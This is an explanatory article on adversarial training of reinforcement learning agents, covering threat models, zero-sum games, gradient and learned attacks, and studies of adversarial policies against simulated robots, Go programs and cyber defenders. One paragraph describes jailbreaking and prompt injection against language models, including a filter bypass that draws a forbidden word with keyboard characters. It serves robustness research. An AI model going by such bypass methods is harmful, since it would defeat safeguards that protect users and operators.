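# Training reinforcement learning agents against future adversaries instead of a fixed perturbation strategy

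## Agents, adversaries and the game between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a number (the reward), and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Agents trained this way steer simulated robots, play board games and operate software. A small change in what an agent senses, or in the world it acts on, can ruin the performance of an agent that had seemed reliable, and someone who searches for such changes will find more damaging ones than would occur by chance. Developers therefore often let an adversary disturb the agent on purpose while it learns, which is called adversarial training.

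How well adversarial training protects an agent depends on the adversary. If the developers choose a method of disturbance in advance and never adapt it to the agent's training (a fixed perturbation strategy), the agent learns to withstand that method. But a future adversary, who may not exist yet, will start from the finished agent and look for whatever weaknesses remain. Preparing the agent for such an adversary can be treated as a game between two players, which takes a few formal definitions to state precisely.

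### A walking robot

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a common test task in the field, simulates a two-legged robot. Six hinges connect its torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet. The robot moves in a flat vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. The simulation advances in steps of 0.008 seconds.

The *state* is everything the simulator needs to compute what happens next. Here it consists of 18 numbers, the positions and velocities of the body. The agent receives 17 of them as its *observation*, all except the distance the robot has covered along the track. An *action* consists of six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hinge. The simulator's mechanics then determine the next state. The *transition function* is the rule that maps a state and an action to the next state, or to a probability for each possible next state.

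At every step the robot earns 1 point for staying upright plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a penalty of at most 0.006 for large torques. The episode ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian, about 57 degrees. Otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps, or eight seconds.

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$, and for the walker the rule is usually a neural network with 17 numbers going in and six torques coming out. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

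$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, suggests reading it as the probability that play continues after the current move. With $\gamma = 0.99$, play would last 100 steps on average, and a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

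The discount also affects how bad an attack looks. A robot walking at one metre per second earns roughly 2 points a step, or about 2,000 undiscounted points in a full episode. An attacker who trips it after 200 steps removes 1,600 of them. With a discount of 0.99 applied from the first step, the same fall removes about 27 points out of 200.

Training adjusts the network to raise the *expected* return, which is the return averaged over the small noise in the robot's starting pose and any randomness in the policy or the world. The setup so far has no adversary trying to make the robot fall.

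### How an adversary reaches the agent

An adversary is anything that chooses disturbances, moves or inputs to lower the agent's return. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by what they alter, mainly separating those that change what the agent observes from those that change how the environment responds.

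In an observation attack, the adversary changes the sensor reading before the agent acts on it. For example, a robot may lean forward by 0.1 radians while the altered reading shows it upright, so the policy fails to correct the lean. The attack doesn't move the robot directly, so it does harm only if the false reading changes the policy's action.

An attack on the dynamics changes what really happens. The adversary may add to the action, so that a hinge receives a torque of 0.6 when the policy chose 0.5. It may also shove the torso or change a physical constant, such as the friction of the feet. (Friction in Walker2D is set in the robot's model file, and until version 5 the two feet had different values, 1.9 on the left and 0.9 on the right.) Schott and colleagues point out that if a shove lands after the agent has picked its action but before the action takes effect, the agent is acting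 on a situation that has already changed. If the shove lands after the step, the agent sees the new situation before it chooses again. Adding to actions is the easiest of these attacks to program, since it only edits a list of numbers, but it is also narrower, because no combination of extra hinge torques reproduces every shove to the torso.

Many real attackers can do neither of these things directly. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car. Pedestrians and other drivers affect its camera image by moving around, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader can place orders that show up in a rival's market data but cannot alter a third party's orders. In these cases, the adversary is another agent in a shared environment and acts through ordinary moves. The walker's adversary could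 be a second robot on the same track, with its joint positions added to the walker's observations. The second robot could trip the walker or just hold a pose that the walker's network handles badly.

For language models, the channel is text. A model observes the text it is given and acts by writing text, which may include commands to other software. Slides by Vassilev for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) show a typical business installation, in which the model draws on documents, databases and web pages and can generate emails or call other programs. An attacker can write to the model directly to try to get around its restrictions, which is called jailbreaking. An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read, which is a form of prompt injection.

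### The threat model

Calling an agent robust means little without saying what it is robust to, since any walking agent falls over if the adversary may apply unlimited force. A *threat model* defines what the adversary may change, by how much, and what it knows about the agent.

The "how much" is the *budget*. For observation attacks, researchers usually write it as a limit on the distance between the true reading $x$ and the altered reading $x'$:

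$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

The subscript $p$ selects how distance is measured. With $p = \infty$, each number may move by at most $\epsilon$, however many of them move. With $p = 2$, the limit applies to the straight-line length of the whole change. If all 17 of the walker's readings move by 0.1, the change is within a limit of 0.1 on the first measure but has a length of about 0.41 on the second. The readings also have different units, so an error of 0.1 is sizeable in the height of a torso that starts at 1.25 metres but slight in the speed of a swinging foot. Unless somebody rescales the readings first, a single $\epsilon$ lets the attacker distort some of them more severely than others.

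There is no obvious way to measure the size of a change to text. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) notes that language is discrete and that altered text must still make sense. Its example is a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word but complies when the word is drawn with keyboard characters. The two requests mean the same thing but are far apart when measured in characters.

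A bigger budget is not always a safer choice. Schott and colleagues warn that a very large set of permitted disturbances forces the policy to prepare for wildly unrealistic conditions, and that in the extreme it chooses all actions with equal probability. A small budget lets the agent walk well but gives no assurance against an attacker who exceeds it.

The remaining part of a threat model is access, which comes in three grades in NIST's scheme:

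- *White-box* access is full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data. An attacker who holds the network's weights can also calculate which small change to the input moves the output most. NIST counts knowledge of the defences here too, and recommends the white-box setting for testing against the worst case.
- *Grey-box* access covers the ground in between. The attacker may know the network's design but not its weights, or the weights but not the training data.
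- *Black-box* access is the ability to send inputs and see what comes out, with little or no knowledge of the inside.

A black-box attacker can still be strong. Gleave and colleagues give their attacker no access to the agent's weights but let it sample the agent's actions without limit, so it can practise against the agent indefinitely. An attacker can also use such samples to build an imitation of the agent, attack the imitation with full knowledge of it, and try the result on the original. Access to the agent is separate from knowledge of the world, so an adversary that cannot see the network may still see the robot's true state while the agent sees a falsified one.

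NIST's list of attacker capabilities also includes control over training data, model parameters and source code. Poisoning the training data is a separate subject. The attacks that matter for a future adversary happen at run time, after the agent has been trained.

### The game

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning has room for only one learner. As Littman observed, any other agent has to count as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He proposed using Markov games instead, a framework that goes back to Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*. The version that matters here has two players with exactly opposed interests. It consists of

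- a set of states $S$;
- a set of actions $A$ for the agent and a set $B$ for the adversary;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ when the agent plays $a$ and the adversary plays $b$ in state $s$;
- a single reward $r(s, a, b)$, which the agent gains and the adversary loses;
- a discount $\gamma$.

The game is called "zero-sum" because the two players' gains, both defined by that single reward, always add up to zero. Depending on the channel of attack, $b$ can be a shift in a sensor reading, an extra torque, the movements of a second robot or a passage of text. The budget determines which $b$ belong to $B$.

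Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $\nu$ for the adversary's. The agent's expected return when they meet is

$$J(\pi, \nu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right]$$

There is usually no policy that does best against every opponent, so "maximise the return" is no longer a complete instruction. The answer Littman takes from game theory is to judge each policy by the opponent that makes it look worst:

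$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ J(\pi, \nu)$$

Read it from the inside out. For a given agent policy, find the adversary that pushes the return lowest, and then choose the agent policy for which that lowest return is highest. Suppose the walker has only two gaits and the adversary only two pushes, with these invented returns:

| | Push from behind | Push from the front | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, upright gait | 240 | 60 | 60 |
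| Slow, crouched gait | 150 | 130 | 130 |

The max-min choice is the crouched gait, which guarantees 130 points. It scores 90 points less than the fast gait when the push comes from behind, but the criterion favors a good worst-case score over higher scores that some opponent can ruin. An agent trained only against pushes from behind would learn the fast gait.

The order of the two operations means that the agent commits to a policy first and the adversary then picks its reply, as a future adversary would. Going first can be a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to always making the same move loses to an opponent who can choose a reply. If policies may randomise, this disadvantage disappears under fairly general conditions, because max-min and min-max then give the same number, called the *value* of the game. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in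 Continuous Control* (2019) sets out this result, which extends Shapley's. However, the theory assumes that both players see the state, and under an observation attack the agent does not, so the guarantee does not carry over directly.

The formula's inner minimum covers every adversary policy the threat model permits, regardless of who finds it or how, so it does not depend on the attacker's level of access. Access to the network's weights may help an attacker find the worst-case policy sooner, but it does not lower the minimum.

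The zero-sum assumption is a simplification. Some attackers want only a particular outcome, such as a crash at a particular spot, and do not care about the rest of the agent's return. Ordinary traffic is not zero-sum either, since drivers mostly share an interest in avoiding collisions. Gleave and colleagues limit their analysis to zero-sum games because even the best possible policy may be exploitable when players need to cooperate. The assumption is cautious for a worst-case analysis, because no opponent within the threat model can lower the agent's return further than one whose only goal is to lower it.

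### When one side stands still

Suppose training is over and the developers freeze the agent. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic, since in safety-critical systems it is standard practice to validate a model and then leave it alone, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. From the adversary's side, the agent is now one more piece of machinery in the environment. Averaging over the agent's choices gives an ordinary transition function,

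$$P^{\pi}(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_{a \in A} \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

and the adversary's reward is $-r$. The game has turned into a single-player reinforcement learning problem. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, write out the same step with the roles reversed.

In a sensor attack on the walker, the simulator produces a true reading and the adversary picks a shift within its budget. The walker's frozen policy receives the shifted reading and returns six torques, the body moves, and the adversary receives the negative of the walker's reward. Then the cycle repeats. Any standard learning algorithm can train the adversary, and it needs access to the agent's actions but not its weights. With only black-box access, even an adversary that knows the physics perfectly has to learn by trial and error, because the agent's unknown policy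 is part of the adversary's transition function.

The solution to the adversary's problem is a *best response* to $\pi$, a policy $\nu$ that makes $J(\pi, \nu)$ as small as possible. There may be several, all with the same return. In a game as small as the table above, one can read it off: the best response to the fast gait is the push from the front. For a robot with continuous torques and a neural network policy, learning finds only an approximation $\hat{\nu}$, and so

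$$J(\pi, \hat{\nu}) \ \ge\ \min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu)$$

An agent's return against a trained adversary is an optimistic estimate of its worst-case return. If the attack fails, the agent may be robust, or the adversary may be poorly trained.

Freezing the adversary likewise gives the agent an ordinary learning problem. The solution is a best response to that adversary, but it is not guaranteed to do well against any other.

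A pair of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best response to the other, so that neither side gains by changing its policy alone. Nash (1950) noted in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. The agent's expected payoff at equilibrium is the value of the game. An agent's *exploitability* is how far below that value a best-responding adversary can push its return. In the table, it is 70 points for the fast gait and zero for the crouched one.

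## What makes a perturbation strategy fixed

A walker that learns the fast gait because it is always pushed from behind has trained against a disturbance that never changes. Most training schemes vary the disturbance more, but they can still be fixed in any of three respects. The developers may generate the disturbance by a set rule, such as adding random noise or a shift calculated from the agent's own network. They may train an adversary and then freeze it. Or they may hold the disturbance's strength constant, whatever produces it. A scheme can be fixed in one respect but not another. For example, an adversary that keeps learning throughout the agent's training may still have a constant force limit.

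### Noise and gradient attacks

Random noise is the simplest rule. At each step the program draws a random shift of length $\epsilon$ and adds it to the agent's observation. The shift does not depend on the agent, so a large part of it usually changes the observation in ways that hardly affect the chosen action.

A gradient attack uses the agent's network to find a more damaging direction. The attacker picks a loss $L$, a number that grows as the policy's output moves away from the action it would otherwise have favoured. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each reading rises. The *fast gradient sign method*, which began as an attack on image classifiers, takes a single step:

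$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big)$$

Every reading moves by $\epsilon$, up or down. Suppose the slope is 3 for the walker's torso angle and −0.2 for the speed of one foot. The attack raises the angle by $\epsilon$ and lowers the speed by $\epsilon$, although the angle matters far more. If the budget limits the straight-line length of the change instead, the attacker keeps the proportions of the gradient:

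$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2}$$

Most of the shift is now in the angle. A small shift of 17 readings in a random direction typically changes the loss about a quarter as much as an equal shift in the gradient direction ($1/\sqrt{17} \approx 0.24$), and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

The slopes are accurate only near the original reading. *Projected gradient descent* therefore takes many small steps of size $\beta$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

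$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_k + \beta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\pi(\cdot \mid x_k))\big)\Big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step has left it.

Gradient attacks do react to the agent. After each training update the program can calculate the gradient from the new weights, so the same reading receives a different shift. What stays the same is the method: the loss, the number of steps and the choice of when to attack. (In their survey, Schott and colleagues also describe a more rigid version, in which the program keeps calculating shifts from the agent's original weights while the agent itself moves on.)

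The method also considers only the next action. It picks the shift that changes that action most, which does not always lower the agent's return. Schott and colleagues give the example of an attack that alters the robot's surroundings to change its next decision as much as possible. The agent usually oscillates, say between left and right, with little effect on its overall behaviour. Some gradient attacks use the agent's *critic*, a second network that estimates future return, as the loss. These attacks partly account for future rewards, but they still choose each shift separately. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning to lower the return of the whole episode can plan a sequence of shifts.

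### An invented two-step example

Suppose an agent can earn a return of 10 in a two-step task, and an attacker may mislead it once. Misleading it at step 1 reduces the return by 1, and misleading it at step 2 reduces the return by 10. An attacker that follows a rule of always acting at step 1 leaves the agent with 9, while one that plans ahead waits for step 2 and leaves it with 0.

An agent trained against the rule learns to protect step 1, because nothing goes wrong at step 2 during training. The planner still reduces its return to 0, but its measured return against the rule rises from 9 to 10, which makes it look completely robust. An agent trained against the planner would learn to protect step 2 instead, and the planner could then only reduce its return to 9, by attacking step 1.

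| Agent | Return against the rule | Return against the planner |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 9 | 0 |
| Trained against the rule, protects step 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Trained against the planner, protects step 2 | 9 | 9 |

Testing these agents only against the rule would rank them in the wrong order. It would give a perfect score to the agent that loses all its points against the planner, and it would score the agent that can never lose more than 1 point no higher than one with no adversarial training.

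Real budgets usually limit the disturbance at each step, not the number of attacks, so a rule that attacks early can still attack later. Planning still helps, because a small error now can put a robot in a posture from which a later error topples it. Developers can also give a rule better timing. Schott and colleagues list one rule that attacks only when the policy strongly prefers a single action, and another that attacks only when the critic's estimate passes a threshold. Either might wait for step 2 here, but an agent could also learn to resist attacks timed that way and remain vulnerable at other moments.

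### Training on gradient perturbations

An early test of gradient perturbations as training material came from Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (2017). They shifted the state $s$ of a simulated robot by

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\nabla_s \lVert \bar a(s) \rVert_2^2$$

where $\bar a(s)$ is the policy's average action in that state. The shift moves the robot towards states in which the policy applies larger forces, which the researchers expected to make it unstable. They used the full gradient and not just its sign, since the numbers in a robot's state measure different physical quantities. The reward does not appear in the formula at all, so the rule rests on a guess about what will hurt the agent.

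One set of experiments disturbed the state directly, and another disturbed physical constants such as mass and friction, keeping them between half and one and a half times their normal values. At each time step the disturbance occurred with probability $\varphi$. Training started with $\varphi = 0$, and $\varphi$ increased every 200 rounds, up to 0.1 for the state and 0.5 for the constants, because the policies needed this gradual increase to converge.

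On a pole-balancing task, agents trained on gradient shifts did best against such shifts at the frequencies used in training. When the shifts were more frequent, agents trained on random noise did better. Against random shifts of the state, however, the gradient-trained agent was much more robust than the noise-trained one. For changes in mass and friction, both kinds of training beat ordinary training, but Mandlekar and colleagues could not tell whether the gradient added a substantial benefit over random variation. Results also varied so much between runs that they trained 15 agents of each type and compared only the best, which makes small differences hard to trust.

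### Randomising the world

Random variation of physical constants is a training method in its own right, called *domain randomisation*. At the start of each episode the program draws a set of constants $\mu$, such as the friction of the floor, the mass of the torso or the noise in a sensor, from a distribution $p$ that the developers chose beforehand. The agent then learns to do well on average:

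$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p}\big[J(\pi, \mu)\big]$$

The max-min criterion takes a minimum over adversaries where this formula takes an average. The difference is largest for rare, severe failures. Suppose that in one draw in a hundred, the walker trips after 200 steps and loses 1,600 of its 2,000 points. The average falls by only 16 points, so training would favour this gait over one that never fell if it earned 20 extra points in each of the other 99 draws. An adversary that could set the constants would choose the bad draw every time and hold the walker to about 400 points.

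Some methods fall between optimizing the average return and optimizing the minimum. EPOpt, which Schott and colleagues include in their survey, runs a batch of episodes with different constants and updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest returns. Active Domain Randomization replaces the preset distribution with a learned one that favours settings in which the agent behaves differently from normal. Its distribution is therefore not fixed, but it still chooses constants once per episode, so it can't time a disturbance for when the robot is off balance.

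### Frozen adversaries and scripted attackers

A learned adversary can plan, but it becomes a fixed strategy once its training stops. In the simplest scheme, the developers train an adversary against the original agent until the adversary stops improving, freeze it, and then train the agent against it. Schott and colleagues say the advantage of this scheme is a lower risk that training drifts far from the normal environment. But they also point out that the agent may overfit to this one adversary, and that the agent reaches new states as it learns. The frozen adversary never met those states in training, so its choices there may be close to arbitrary. The agent's return may then rise only because the adversary attacks poorly in those states.

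Hand-written attackers can cause the same overfitting. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) measured it in a simulated company network, where a defending agent watches noisy alerts and can inspect machines, restore them or set up decoys. The defender loses points for each compromised machine, depending on how severe the compromise is, and for each restore, so a perfect game scores 0. The simulator comes with two scripted attackers. BLine knows the network's layout in advance, while Meander has to discover it and tries to compromise each part of the network before moving to the next.

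The researchers trained six defenders on a mixture of these attackers and then changed one of Meander's rules. The original script does not attack a machine it has already broken into, even if the defender has since thrown it out. The new version, RandomMeander, may attack any machine it knows about, so it wastes turns on machines it already holds. Three simple, untrained defenders all did better against it. One that took no action, for example, improved from −972 to −794. But five of the six trained defenders did worse, by 11% to 65%.

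| Defender | Score against Meander | Score against RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: restore machines | −192.6 | −175.2 |
| Vote among several groups of trained models | −19.5 | −26.8 |
| Single tuned model | −22.8 | −37.5 |
| Two-level model (action first, then target) | −57.9 | −42.1 |

The two-level model was the only trained defender to improve, but it was the weakest of the six against both attackers. Wolk and colleagues suggest it had adapted less closely to the details of the training attackers. They attribute part of the general decline to RandomMeander retaking machines it had lost, a behavior the defenders had not seen before.

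The losses were small in absolute terms, and all the trained defenders remained far better than the simple ones. But nobody had designed RandomMeander to exploit these agents. Its effect comes from changing one rule in a way that makes the attacker less efficient, so it gives little idea of how much an attacker trained against the finished defenders could achieve.

In *Towards Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (2024), learned network defenders kept some of their skill against unseen types of attacker, and those trained against several types earned better rewards on average. Training against a single attacker may not help even against that attacker. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a defender trained only on Meander scored slightly lower against Meander than one trained on both scripts. Training against a variety of fixed attackers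 therefore seems useful, although every attacker in these comparisons except the learned ones in the 2024 work followed a script.

### Fixed strength

Even an adversary that keeps learning needs a limit on its force, and a constant limit is hard to set well. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) trained simulated robots whose actions blended the agent's choice with an adversary's. When the adversary's share was 1%, the robots performed as well in the normal environment as robots trained without an adversary. At 20%, returns fell sharply in two of the three tasks, but the robots generally coped better with changes to their body mass. Between these settings, normal performance tended to fall as the adversary's share rose, though not steadily, so finding a good value for each task takes repeated training runs.

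A weak disturbance seldom puts the agent in a situation from which it has to recover, while a strong one can make the task impossible, so that good and bad actions lead to the same low return and the agent has nothing to learn from. The same strength can be too weak at one point in an episode and too strong at another. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can recover even if an attacker hides nearly everything from it, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible. The agent should learn to take a safe detour if there is one, but if the bridge is the only route, the attack has to be weaker there or training fails.

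Their solution is to limit the damage an attack may do instead of the size of the disturbance. For an action $a$ in state $s$, let $Q_{\text{clean}}$ be the best return still achievable without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable under the worst attack within the budget. An attack is *$\alpha$-reward-preserving* if a policy adapted to it can still achieve at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

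With $\alpha = 0$ the attacker may use the whole budget, and with $\alpha = 1$ it may not reduce the achievable return at all. If the clean value is 100, the worst value is 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the agent must still be able to achieve a return of at least 68.

$\alpha$ also determines how much return the agent should give up for safety. If attacks push the return down to this floor, the agent should prefer a safer route when it raises the worst-case return by more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the return it loses in normal conditions. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a detour that loses 10 points in normal conditions has to improve the worst case by more than 15.

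Nobody can calculate these best returns exactly for a large neural network, so the method approximates them with a copy of the agent that lags slightly behind it. A gradient rule sets the direction of each disturbance. A separate critic estimates the return for each of 40 candidate strengths, and the program finds the largest strength whose estimated return stays above the floor. It then draws a strength at random, so that 99% of draws fall at or below that value. The occasional stronger attack gives the critic data on the whole range.

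Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, by attacking its observations. Agents trained at one constant attack strength did well at that strength and worse at much smaller or larger ones. Agents trained at strengths drawn uniformly at random held up over a wider range. In the main comparison, the reward-preserving agent with $\alpha = 0.6$ beat the randomly trained agents at every strength, and also when there was no attack. In further tests with other ways of choosing the attack's direction, agents specialised for a particular strength sometimes did slightly better than the reward-preserving agent at that strength, but did worse at others.

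The experiments used three training runs per setting and did not include attacks on the dynamics. In the main comparison, the same gradient rule set the direction of the disturbances in both training and testing. The results therefore support adapting the strength of an attack, but they do not show how the agent would perform against an adversary that learned a different way of attacking it.

### Where fixed strategies are useful

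Fixed rules take little compute to set up. A one-step gradient attack needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute. Attacking all 1,000 steps of a walker episode takes the equivalent of about 3,000 forward passes, or about 150,000 if the attack uses 50 gradient steps each time. A learned adversary needs a full reinforcement learning run before its first useful attack. After that it needs only one forward pass per step, so it can take less compute overall when attacking one frozen agent many times. While the agent is still training, though, the developers have to keep updating the adversary, whereas a gradient rule needs only the agent's latest weights.

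Fixed rules also make tests easier to repeat. Two laboratories that use the same noise, budget and random seeds can compare their agents under the same disturbances, without checking how well each adversary learned. A fixed test is most informative when the agent fails, because an attack that succeeds with little compute already proves a weakness.

Many disturbances, such as wet floors, worn joints and drifting sensors, involve no attacker and don't change in response to the robot's policy. If the developers know roughly how often these conditions occur, they can set the distribution $p$ to match. The average return that domain randomisation maximises is then a good estimate of the return the robot will get in use.

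## The argument for preparing for adversaries that do not yet exist

An attacker differs from a wet floor in that it can study the finished robot before deciding what to do. The argument for preparing for such attackers has four premises:

1. A deployed policy changes slowly, and outsiders can watch it act or play against it.
2. An attacker can therefore optimise an attack on it after training has ended.
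3. Training an agent against one attack can repair the weakness that attack used, but leave other weaknesses in place or create new ones.
4. The agent's score against its training adversary therefore overstates its security.

The conclusion is that developers should train the agent to lose as little as possible against the best response to its final policy.

Whether outsiders can reach a policy, and how often it changes, depends on the deployment. An attacker can't study a robot in a locked test hall, but can play unlimited practice matches against a computer opponent that ships with a video game. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) addresses the video game case, in which a vendor releases an agent and a player trains an adversary to beat it for fun or profit. The paper's adversary won 98% of its games against an agent for the strategy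 game StarCraft II.

How much practice a successful attack takes and whether repairing one weakness leaves others are empirical questions. The claim about scores is mostly arithmetic. No adversary can push the return lower than a best response does, so a score against the training adversary overstates the agent's worst-case return unless that adversary happens to be a best response to the finished agent. For the walker's fast gait, trained on pushes from behind, the score is 180 points too high.

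The conclusion also requires a value judgement missing from the premises, namely that the worst case matters enough to justify some loss of performance under ordinary conditions.

### How slowly is slowly enough?

A developer might hope to stay safe by updating the policy now and then. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, derived a limit on how much a small update can help. Suppose that in every state the new policy stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the old one, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Then the return of the best possible attack changes by at most

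$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln 2}\;\Delta_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest difference between the attacker's and the agent's reward in a single step. As the update shrinks, so does the protection it can give. The bound is very loose, however. With a discount of 0.99, the factor in front of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is about 11,700 times $\Delta_{\max}$, while the attack's return can never exceed 100 times $\Delta_{\max}$. The formula therefore rules out a large benefit only for minute updates.

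A large update to an agent can defeat an attack completely. Bui and colleagues give the example of an agent that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. An adversary that has learned to play paper wins every game until the agent switches to scissors, and then loses every game. Something similar happened in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Its adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the latest network of the Go program KataGo, which played without search, but became worse at beating an older network as its training went on. A changed agent is safe only until the attacker trains again, so it matters how long that takes.

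### Attacks on frozen robots

Gleave and colleagues measured this in four two-player games between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans and Sumo Ants, two humanoids or two four-legged robots meet in a round arena, and a robot wins by staying up after its opponent has fallen.

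Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that an earlier project had trained in pairs by self-play. Each agent had practised against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze these agents and trained adversaries against them for 20 million steps, between 1.5% and 2.9% as long. An adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training one took about eight hours on four processor cores. The researchers trained five adversaries against each agent and kept the best.

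In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 87% of games, while a normal blocker won 48%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. To test whether seeing the adversary caused the falls, the researchers fixed the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value. This blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker but beat the adversary 99% of the time.

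Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. The adversary's posture worked because training had selected it for its effect on this runner's network.

The attack did not succeed everywhere. In Sumo Humans, a player that lies down loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the arena. One of the three agents fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less often than normal opponents did. It did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that agents are easier to attack when they observe more numbers that the adversary controls. A humanoid opponent has 24 joint positions, while an ant has 15. But the comparison covers only two bodies, and a four-legged robot may simply be harder to topple.

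### Retraining the runner

The obvious remedy is to train the runner against the adversary that beat it. Gleave and colleagues tried this in two ways. One runner trained only against the adversary, while the other faced either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each episode. The training lasted 20 million steps, the same as the adversary's (Gleave, 2020, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*).

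| Runner | Normal blocker wins | First adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | 87% |
| Blinded to its opponent's position | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained against the adversary and a normal blocker | 57% | about 10% |

The runner trained only against the adversary also cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but it lost the ability to play against a normal blocker.

The researchers then froze both retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. Like the first, they lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner. A developer who had tested the retrained runners only against the first adversary would have reported that they won about 90% of games under attack. A new attacker with eight hours of computing could reduce that to about 13% or less.

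The new adversaries could also beat the original runner, so its weakness to tripping was probably there from the start, and retraining did not remove it. The first adversary had won in a different way.

Gleave reads the result more hopefully, arguing that the retrained runner was "meaningfully more robust" in at least one respect, because the adversary could no longer win by confusing it from a distance and had to make physical contact. This may be right, and further rounds of retraining might also have protected the runner against tripping. But one round did not reduce the number of games a new attacker could win.

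Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, ran many such rounds on a different task. Their controller steers two simulated wind turbines, one behind the other, to raise their total power, while an adversary falsifies the sensor readings. In each round they trained a controller against the latest adversary, then a new adversary against that controller. The new adversaries consistently defeated the controllers they had trained against, and few controllers outperformed ordinary operation across a broad range of adversaries.

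Many reports of successful retraining do not test whether a new adversary could beat the retrained agent. Bui and colleagues retrained the You Shall Not Pass runner against an adversary produced by their own method, and its win rate against that adversary rose from 33% to 88%. They presented the result as resilience to adversarial policies in general, but they trained no new adversary against the retrained runner. Their tests do show that some protection carries over from one attack to another. Runners retrained against adversaries from two older methods won 46% and 58% of games against Bui and colleagues' adversary, which they had not been trained against. However, that adversary had been trained to beat the original runner and was not trained further against the retrained ones.

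### Agents that resisted new adversaries

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) got a more encouraging result with attacks on actions. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they trained simulated robots to drive to a goal. The adversary tries to steer the robot to a different place by adding its own numbers to the robot's two motor commands, one for moving and one for turning. When the robot reaches either place, the simulator sets two new places, so a 1,000-step episode can contain many successes for each side.

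Lee and colleagues took five agents that were vulnerable to this attack and continued their training with the adversary active. On average, the adversary's successes fell from about 10.8 per episode to 6.0, and the agents reached their own goals 5.7 times instead of once. Without any attack, the agents' successes fell from 11.5 to 9.4. But the results varied widely between agents, and only three of the five had learned to resist the attack. The researchers then trained new adversaries from scratch. These adversaries could not learn an effective attack against the three resistant agents, but the other two agents remained vulnerable.

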